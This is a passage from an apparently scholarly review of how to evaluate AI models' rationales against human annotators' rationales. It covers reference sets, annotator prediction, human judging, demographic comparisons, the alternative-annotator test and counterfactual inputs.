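Extra references can raise the best-match scores of both good and bad outputs, so agreement with people improves only if the good ones gain more. Oh and colleagues found that adding ChatGPT's paraphrases as references raised BLEU by 0.227 for questions that people had accepted and by 0.035 for those they had rejected. BLEU's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.20 to 0.36. BLEURT rose by almost the same amount for accepted questions (0.040) as for rejected ones (0.037), and its correlation rose only from 0.47 to 0.50.

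BLEU gained so much because short questions can match word for word. "What is the definition of sustainable energy?" scored 0 against a reference that asked what it means if energy is sustainable. It scored 1 once ChatGPT produced the identical question as a paraphrase. The quality of the paraphrases also mattered. BLEURT's correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.43 when a weaker model wrote the paraphrases.

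In SQuALITY, the reference answers average 237 words, so an exact match is practically impossible. For the better of the two models that people rated, ROUGE-1 was 37.9 when averaged over the four references and 41.5 when only the best match counted. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to how close these scores are. That can only be part of the explanation, since even a small gain would help if it went mainly to the good answers.

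Another possible reason is that the systems differed too little in quality. In SQuALITY, people rated the two models' answers 18 and 28 out of 100 overall on average, and the human answers 91. The automatic scores distinguished human answers from model answers, but among the model answers their correlation with the ratings was close to zero. In GUMSum, by contrast, all four language models averaged above 4 out of 5 on every criterion, and people often rated them higher than the human writers. A score based on resemblance to human summaries can't show that a summary is better than they are. The SummEval improvement came from tests on 16 older systems, built between 2017 and 2019.

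These studies differ in task, length, metric and systems, so none of these explanations is established. Highlights are probably more like quiz questions than SQuALITY's answers, because they are short enough to match a reference exactly. That would be a reason to add references.

The study of conversations suggests that the benefit of adding references can be large. With one reference, human replies scored lower on BLEU than three of the four dialogue systems. With several references, the human replies scored highest, at 0.164 against 0.106 for the best system. Some of that gap may come from shared style, because the same person could have written both the human reply and the added references.

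The paraphrases in the quiz study all ask the same question, so the levelling off shows how many *wordings* are useful, not how many different reasons. It therefore doesn't show that five references are enough for rationales. If 10% of people give a particular reason, five independent references would include it only 41% of the time.

Gupta and colleagues suggest collecting more references where more replies are possible. "What did you do yesterday?" needs more references than "Would you like to dance?" Similarly, a long film review may need more than two short sentences that contradict each other because of a single word.

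VariErr NLI would allow a direct test on rationales. One could score each explanation against those of one, two or three other annotators and check how well the scores predict whether people accepted it.

### Predicting what each annotator would say

One can also test whether a rationale matches a particular person's, rather than anyone's. Sarumi and colleagues trained a system on VariErr NLI to predict the labels and explanations of each of the dataset's four annotators. The system receives the two sentences along with the annotator's identity, age, gender, nationality and education. A valid reason that another annotator gave counts as a miss, which is fair because the task is to predict what this annotator would say.

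They tested two versions on 50 items. In the first, the model that writes the explanations receives all its information as text. In the second, it also receives the label classifier's internal representation of the sentences and the annotator. The explanations scored 51.0 and 53.4 out of 100, respectively, for similarity in meaning to the annotator's own.

These scores don't show that the system learned how individuals reason. All four annotators were explaining the same pairs of sentences, so any sensible explanation will resemble theirs to some extent. Sarumi and colleagues don't report whether an explanation generated for one annotator is closer to that person's than to the others', which would be a more informative comparison. They found that some annotators were easier to predict. With the second version, ROUGE-L was 34.1 for one annotator and 17.9 for another, but this difference could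 reflect writing style rather than reasoning.

They also credit explanations with raising the F1 score for labels from 70.5 to 93.9. But they froze the classifier before training the model that writes the explanations, so learning to explain can't have changed the classifier's predictions. The 70.5 comes from an earlier paper, and a difference in classifier training or evaluation seems a more likely cause of the increase.

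Even a system that predicted annotators perfectly would measure something different from a set-valued reference, because it would also reproduce the explanations that the annotators themselves later rejected.

### Asking people to judge a rationale directly

People can also judge a rationale without any reference, as in the second round of VariErr NLI. A rationale can then pass even if it gives a reason nobody thought of in advance. But people have to judge the rationales of every new system, as they do when checking unmatched rationales by hand.

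The question put to the judges matters. Muscato and colleagues had five people rate the plausibility of a model's highlights for 40 posts from 1 to 5. The judges had to consider whether each highlight made sense and whether they would select similar words themselves. The second criterion brings back a single reference, the judge's own choice of words, so a judge who would have marked other words has a reason to give a valid highlight a low rating. VariErr NLI avoided this by asking only whether an explanation made sense for its label.

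Agreement among the five judges was low. For a post about girls joining the Boy Scouts, the plausibility ratings were 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The judges also had to rate whether the highlight reflected what had influenced the model, which they had no way of knowing.

A fluent rationale might also persuade judges to accept a bad reason. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested a related effect on 100 questions from two commonsense benchmarks, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA, using the correct answer and one wrong answer for each question. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. People read one or both arguments, then rated how plausible the answer was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table shows how the average ratings differed from those people gave without arguments in an earlier study.

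| Argument shown | Social IQa: correct answers | Wrong answers | CommonsenseQA: correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.26 | +0.47 | −0.44 | +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39 | −0.49 | −1.08 | −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 | +0.05 | −0.65 | −0.17 |

Arguments against correct answers had the largest effect, lowering ratings by more than a point. One was that a bedroom is an implausible place to listen to the radio in private because many people share their homes. Arguments in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible but correct answers less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people question whether it is obvious. Showing both arguments did not return correct answers to their original ratings.

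These people rated answers, not rationales, so the evidence is indirect. It is still relevant because judging whether a reason supports a label involves thinking about how plausible the label is. A well-written argument could make the label seem more plausible and the reason look better.

Replacing human raters with language models may not help. Arguments for wrong answers raised the average ratings from 17 models by 0.8 to 1.0 points, about twice the increase in people's ratings. The models are from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might be less affected.

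Researchers can reduce the problem by having judges choose a label before they see the rationale, and can measure it by including fluent rationales for wrong labels. If judges often accept those, their approval of the other rationales is weak evidence that the reasons are valid.

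## Human and model rationales compared: do models reason like people?

In the film review example, the model marked {script, sharp}, exactly as annotator B did. It is tempting to conclude that the model reasoned as B did, but that conclusion needs four assumptions:

1. The match would be unlikely if the model and B had different reasons.
2. The model's rationale reflects what the model used.
3. B's rationale reflects what B used.
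4. A model and a person who use the same words also process them in the same way.

The last assumption can fail even if the others hold. The two-word classifier, which checks only for "superb" or "sharp", would also label a review positive if it called the script "anything but sharp", which B presumably wouldn't do. Even two networks trained on the same data can produce the same outputs through different mechanisms.

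A low score against one person's rationale does not show that a model reasons differently from people, because the model may have given another valid reason.

Adding references reduces this problem but makes a match less informative. If a program marks two of the review's nine words at random, its average best match is 0.22 with one reference, 0.34 with two and 0.40 with all three. A score of 0.5 is therefore well above chance with one reference but only slightly above it with three.

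### Six groups of people and 16 models

Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, asked whose highlights models match. They recruited younger and older crowdworkers (split at about age 36) who identified as Black, Latino or white, which made six groups. After exclusions, there were 7,458 annotations from 744 people, with one annotation from each group for every item. The items were 480 customer reviews from DynaSent, 263 sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and 500 commonsense questions (CoS-E). Annotators labelled each item themselves and then highlighted the words that supported their label.

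To separate differences in reasons from differences in labels, Jakobsen and colleagues compared highlights only where all six annotators had chosen the same label. This left 209, 152 and 161 items in the three datasets, and the highlights still differed. In the two sentiment tasks, young Black annotators agreed least with the other groups, while older white annotators tended to agree with other groups more.

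Only one person from each group annotated each item, so the study can't show whether two members of the same group would have agreed any better. Each group's average also depends on just 26 to 50 people per dataset, so a few unusual annotators could shift it.

Jakobsen and colleagues then trained 16 BERT-type models on each task and used two methods to rank words by their importance to the models' predictions. Attention rollout traces attention weights through the network's layers, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the layers to the input. From each ranking, the researchers kept about as many words as the relevant group usually marked, roughly 30% of the text.

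On the sentiment data, the models' rationales generally matched those of older annotators better than those of younger annotators of the same ethnicity, except on SST-2, where they matched young white annotators better than older white ones. On the commonsense questions, the groups differed little. Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that models are biased towards older and white annotators. They also found that a model that agreed well with a group's labels did not necessarily match the group's highlights.

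These differences are small, and the overall agreement is low. With LRP, the average token F1 over all 16 models was 0.29, and the average gap between a model's best-matched and worst-matched group was 0.054. If a person marks 30% of the words and a program marks 30% at random, the expected token F1 is about 0.3. By this measure, the average model hardly matched human rationales better than chance. Token F1 also rises with the share of words marked, so a group that highlights more words can score higher even if its reasoning is no more like the model's.

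Jakobsen and colleagues usually found that larger models' rationales agreed less with people's, though they had expected the opposite. With attention rollout, agreement fell with model size on all three datasets. With LRP, the fall was significant only on DynaSent, and agreement rose with size on the commonsense questions. Because the models were the same, the trend depends partly on the method used to extract their rationales.

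Later studies that compared models with demographic groups looked at judgements rather than highlights, and their results are mixed. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found that language models' judgements of what is reasonable were closer to those of older, white, male and more educated people. But *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that the best-matched groups varied between datasets, and that the probability of agreeing with any group stayed between 0.46 and 0.55. The evidence therefore does not establish that models generally reason more like one group than others.

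### What has changed with large language models

Newer studies often ask the model itself to mark the words behind its answer. Brandl and Eberle did this with four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, reusing the SST-2 highlights that Jakobsen and colleagues had collected. The models' agreement with human highlights depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Cohen's kappa between models and people |
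|---|---|
| Sentiment of English film reviews | Mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Signs of forced labour in news articles | 0.12 to 0.48, depending on the sign |
| Evidence for or against claims about the climate | 0.12 to 0.24 |

On the climate claims, pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.36, higher than any model's. The comparison probably favored the models, because Brandl and Eberle scored them against the combined marks of three people and only on evidence the models had classified correctly. Brandl and Eberle also warn that the models had probably seen the film reviews in training, and possibly human rationales too. Some of the higher agreement on the reviews could come from memorization.

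The relationship with model size has also changed. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, to edit a text just enough to reverse their own prediction. The share of edits that fell on words people had marked as evidence rose strongly with model size (a correlation of 0.78). Larger models also reversed their own predictions more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size.

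Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at identifying the evidence behind their decisions. But larger models may just be better at editing text to change its label. Anyone who wants to make the film review negative has to change "superb" and "sharp", regardless of how they classified it. The new result also doesn't contradict the 2023 one, because Jakobsen and colleagues scored attributions from smaller models trained for a single task.

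In the same experiment, when Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to identify the key evidence before editing, more of the edits fell on human-marked words, but fewer of them reversed the prediction. Overlap can therefore mislead, since the rationales looked more human but were less informative about the model.

### Learning to explain like people

Developers can also raise overlap deliberately. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) trained a text classifier's attention on words that people had highlighted, and human judges preferred its explanations. This training might also change how the classifier reaches its answers.

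Choosing a better prompt does not change the network. Mihaila wrote seven prompts for producing highlights and kept the one that did best on examples people had marked. *LIME-LLM* (2026) describes the same procedure and reports an F1 of 0.88 for ungrammatical sentences. *LiTEx* found that giving models a type of reasoning to use made their written explanations more similar to human ones, but giving them highlights did not.

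If the same model can score higher or lower depending on the prompt, its score partly measures how well the prompt describes the task of explaining. Selecting a prompt for its overlap with human rationales is fine if the aim is to produce rationales that people find natural, but a developer who does this can't then cite the overlap as evidence that the model reasons like people.

### Comparing a model with a left-out person

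A raw score needs a human baseline, since people rarely agree perfectly. A fair way to get one is to leave out each annotator in turn, score that person against the others, and score the model against the same others. This gives the model and the person equally many references. With best match, the film review gives these results:

| Person left out | References | Person's score | Model's score |
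|---|---|---|---|
| A: {acting, superb} | B and C | 0.5 | 1 |
| B: {script, sharp} | A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C: {superb, sharp} | A and B | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.83 |

The model would get 1 if scored against all three people, but each person can be scored against only the other two. The model is still ahead when it also has only two references. It gave the same reason as B, so it gets full marks whenever B is one of the references. When B is left out, the model and B get the same score.

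Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. For each item and each left-out person j, they compare two numbers:

person's score = average similarity between j and the other annotators

model's score = average similarity between the model and those same annotators

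Let ρ(model) be the share of items on which the model's score is at least as high as the person's, and ρ(person) the share on which the person's is at least as high as the model's. The model beats that person if a significance test supports

ρ(model) > ρ(person) − ε

The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. A model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with at least one prompting method.

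Those datasets contain labels, ratings and short descriptions. One could apply the test to rationales, using token F1 to measure similarity, although averaging would again penalise unusual but valid reasons.

The test requires the same annotators to label many items, but in large datasets they often don't. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by replacing one human annotation per item with the model's and checking whether agreement within the group gets much worse. By default, disagreement may grow by at most 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 35% of model-dataset pairs passed, rising to 47% when each model used its best prompt.

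Replacing A, B and C in turn with the model raises Krippendorff's alpha for the film review from 0.17 to an average of 0.31. But Omar and colleagues recommend their test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, reasoning that annotators must share some signal for the model to preserve. That would rule out the film review, even though all its highlights are good. They also warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators.

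### Why beating people does not show a human process

Calderon and colleagues prove that a program that always outputs the annotators' majority label does at least as well as every left-out person on every item. It ties with a person who chose the majority label and does better than one who chose another label, because the majority label has more support among the remaining annotators. Such a program could look up the votes without reading the text.

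The proof covers labels and numerical ratings, but highlights can behave similarly. In the film review, the majority highlight, {superb, sharp}, scores 0.83 over two references, the same as the model.

A program can also outscore people by always giving the most common reason. In the earlier example with one common reason and three rarer ones, a program that did this matched at least one of three people 97% of the time, compared with 76% for one that varied its reasons as people do. Scoring above people is therefore a sign that a program's reasons are more typical than those of real people.

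A similar result for labels comes from *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), where six people categorised 1,150 web documents between them, and each person agreed more with two language models than with the other people. The models may have been closer to a consensus, or the people may have been less careful, but the higher agreement can't mean that the models were more humanlike than the people.

Models don't always do better than people. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), people agreed with each other significantly more than models agreed with people about which words in a translation were wrong. They were marking errors rather than reasons, but the task of marking words is similar.

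### Right answers from unintended rules

Written rationales allow a different comparison, because we can check whether the stated reason would work in other cases. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, did this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

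The researchers asked three models to complete each puzzle's grid and state the rule, and compared their answers with those people gave in an earlier study. They classified each rule as intended, unintended (it fits the examples but misses the concept behind the puzzle) or incorrect (it doesn't fit the examples). The models received the grids as tables of numbers and could run Python code.

| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
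|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to keep only the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them and take the second smallest. This rule fit the examples and produced the right grid. In another puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removed the first two. This rule also fit the examples, but it produced the wrong grid.

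As Beger and colleagues say, an "unintended" rule is not necessarily wrong. More than one rule can fit a few examples, much as more than one model can fit a dataset. The models also received the colours as numbers, so those numbers were a real feature of their input. People saw the colours and could not have used the numbers. Nobody has tested whether people would use similar rules if they, like the models, received tables of numbers.

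Still, an unintended rule can be worse in practice. If someone renumbered the colours, the intended rule would give the same result, but Gemini's might not. It is better to judge a rule by whether it still works after such a change than by whether it was intended.

The gap between models and people is also less certain than it appears in the table, because about 19% of the human rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. In the worst case, if all of those had been unintended or incorrect, the human share of such rules would be about 26%, almost the same as for o3 and Gemini. The true gap is probably substantial. Beger and colleagues tested only models from 2025.

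In over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, the model's grid followed from the rule it stated, whether or not the grid was correct. This is good evidence that the rule and the grid are connected, but the model could have used a different rule that gives the same grid. The models' rules also varied from run to run. When each model attempted 48 puzzles three times, its rules fell into the same class all three times on only 54% to 56% of the puzzles that could be compared.

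When the models received images, they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. For o3, the rates were 40.0% and 29.2%. A model can evidently state a human-like rule that it can't apply, and it can also get the right answer from a rule no person would give.

### Do human rationales report human reasoning?

So far we have assumed that people's rationales accurately describe their reasoning. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) argued that people often can't observe the processes behind their own judgements. In one study, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings, and they strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position had influenced them.

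Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices with shared ideas about what usually causes what. An observer with the same ideas could then give the same explanation without having made the choice. If this is right, it is not surprising that language models and people agree, since the models will have learned the same ideas from human writing. A person and a model could give the same reasons even if neither had used those reasons to choose.

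Later replies narrowed the claim. Smith and Miller (1978) objected that the researchers could compare many shoppers' choices while each shopper saw only their own, so a shopper's failure to notice an effect of position does not show that people have no access to their reasoning. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people's reports are most reliable when they think aloud about what they are attending to, and less reliable when someone asks them afterwards why they did something.

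Highlights fall somewhere in between. Annotators made the decision moments ago and still have the text in front of them, but they are asked why they made it. Their reports are probably most accurate for short texts with obvious cues. For example, the word "superb" very likely influenced someone who called the review positive.

We can test this only indirectly. For example, one group could read the review with "sharp" and another without it. If their ratings differed, we would know that the word matters on average, but not whether it mattered to B.

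### Predicting, giving reasons and explaining

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, a position paper from May 2026, applies these doubts to models that explain *people's* decisions. It distinguishes between predicting what someone will choose, giving a plausible reason for the choice, and identifying what actually produced it. A system could predict B's label and write a convincing reason for it without any information about how B decided. Accurate predictions and plausible reasons, even together, are therefore not evidence that a system has identified what produced a decision.

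The paper argues that a researcher who claims to have an explanation should first specify what it is supposed to identify, such as the information a person attended to. The researcher then needs evidence that could not also come from a system that only predicts and is good at writing reasons. For a claim about attention, that might be a record of where the person looked. The claim should also be limited to the task and the people in the study.

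The standard is demanding enough that most human annotators wouldn't meet it either, since their highlights give plausible reasons for the label but no independent evidence of what produced it. That seems to be a fair consequence of the argument. When we compare a model's highlight with a person's, we are therefore comparing two reports, and we may not know how accurate either one is.

### Asking for a reason can change the answer

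Asking a model for a reason can also affect the decision that the reason is supposed to explain. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (July 2026), Cai, Hu and colleagues had three language models play survey respondents with views on affordable housing. The models answered the same questions in three formats: a choice alone, a choice followed by a reason, and a reason followed by a choice. The table shows how often a model's choice differed from the one it made without giving a reason.

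| Model | Reason after the choice | Reason before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

The middle column is a control, because a reason given after a choice can't have influenced it. Each answer was generated separately, with some randomness, so a few choices would differ anyway. This randomness may explain much of the change for Phi-4, but giving the reason first clearly affected the choices of Gemma and Qwen.

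A model asked for a reason before it chooses may therefore explain a different choice from the one it would have made directly. This matters for comparisons with people because studies differ in whether they ask for the label or the evidence first. Brandl and Eberle asked for the label first on film reviews but for the evidence first on climate claims. Cai and colleagues did not test whether giving a reason first changes people's choices in the same way.

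### The case for still using overlap

The best case for measuring overlap with human rationales is that when a rationale is meant for a reader, it matters whether it resembles the reasons people accept, however the model reached its answer. A moderator who sees the highlighted words in a flagged post can check them against the post and decide what to do. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that models' explanations of their own answers can be highly useful for such decisions even if their faithfulness is questionable.

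Checking overlap is also an easy way to find problems. If we know from experiments that a model relied on certain words, and on many items those words match none of the reasons in a large, well-checked set, the model may be using a shortcut, like the surgical ink in the skin-cancer images. Beger and colleagues found the models' odd rules by comparing the models' reasons with the intended ones.

Overlap has some value even as evidence about reasoning if three conditions are met. The developers should not have tuned the model or the prompt on the same kind of rationale. The score should be well above those of both random marking and a program that always gives the most common reason. A separate test should also show that the model used what it marked. A high score would then support the claim that the model and people use similar evidence, but it would not show what they do with that evidence.

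### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

Altered inputs can separate reasoners that agree on the original text. This table compares someone who understands the review with the two-word classifier:

| Text | A person who understands it | The two-word classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The acting is superb and the script is sharp | Positive | Positive |
| The acting is far from superb and the script is anything but sharp | Negative | Positive |
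| The acting moved me to tears and the script is a joy | Positive | Negative |

The classifier and the person could highlight the same parts of the first text, but the other two texts show that they follow different rules. To compare a model with people, we should change the text in many such ways and see whether the model's answers and reasons change when people's do.

Cai and colleagues made this kind of comparison with 843 people. When a proposed housing development moved from two miles away to an eighth of a mile, people's support fell by 0.465 points on a four-point scale. It fell 0.285 points more among homeowners than among renters. Qwen 2.5 14B produced a gap close to this, at 0.242 points.

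That match on average does not show that Qwen responded as people do. Its difference was too small among Republicans (0.044, compared with 0.335 for people) and too large among Independents (0.500, compared with 0.326 for people). Asking about the nearby site first instead of last also shifted Qwen's overall result by 0.367. The shift for people was 0.036, too small to distinguish from zero, but Cai and colleagues did not directly test whether the model was more sensitive to order than people were.

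Shared errors also provide evidence, because there are usually more ways to be wrong than right. If a person and a model each get 90% of items right and make mistakes independently, both will be right or both wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items. A higher figure means they tend to fail on the same items.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found something similar for labels. They had 13 language models, three trained coders and 165 crowdworkers classify texts from 14 political science studies. Recent models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, and models disagreed most on the texts that also divided people. Clearer instructions improved agreement both among people and between people and models.

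Nakamura and colleagues attribute the shared disagreement to ambiguity in the texts and instructions. This is plausible, but it weakens the result as evidence of similar reasoning, because ambiguous texts are hard for any reader. The evidence would be stronger if models and people made the same mistake on clear texts, such as reading "not bad at all" as criticism, and gave the same reason for it.

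Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, created 1,600 new puzzles for the 16 ConceptARC concepts and examined how models represent the puzzles internally. The representations clustered mainly by the operation required, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, and less by concepts such as "inside and outside". An independent annotator, by contrast, identified the intended concept for 96.75% of the puzzles.

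This doesn't yet show a difference between models and people. The annotator had a list of the 16 concepts to choose from, and someone sorting the puzzles freely might also put all the recolouring puzzles together. To find out, researchers could ask people which puzzles are similar, then compare their groupings with the models'. They could then change a puzzle's operation while keeping its concept, or the reverse, and see which change causes more trouble for people and for models.
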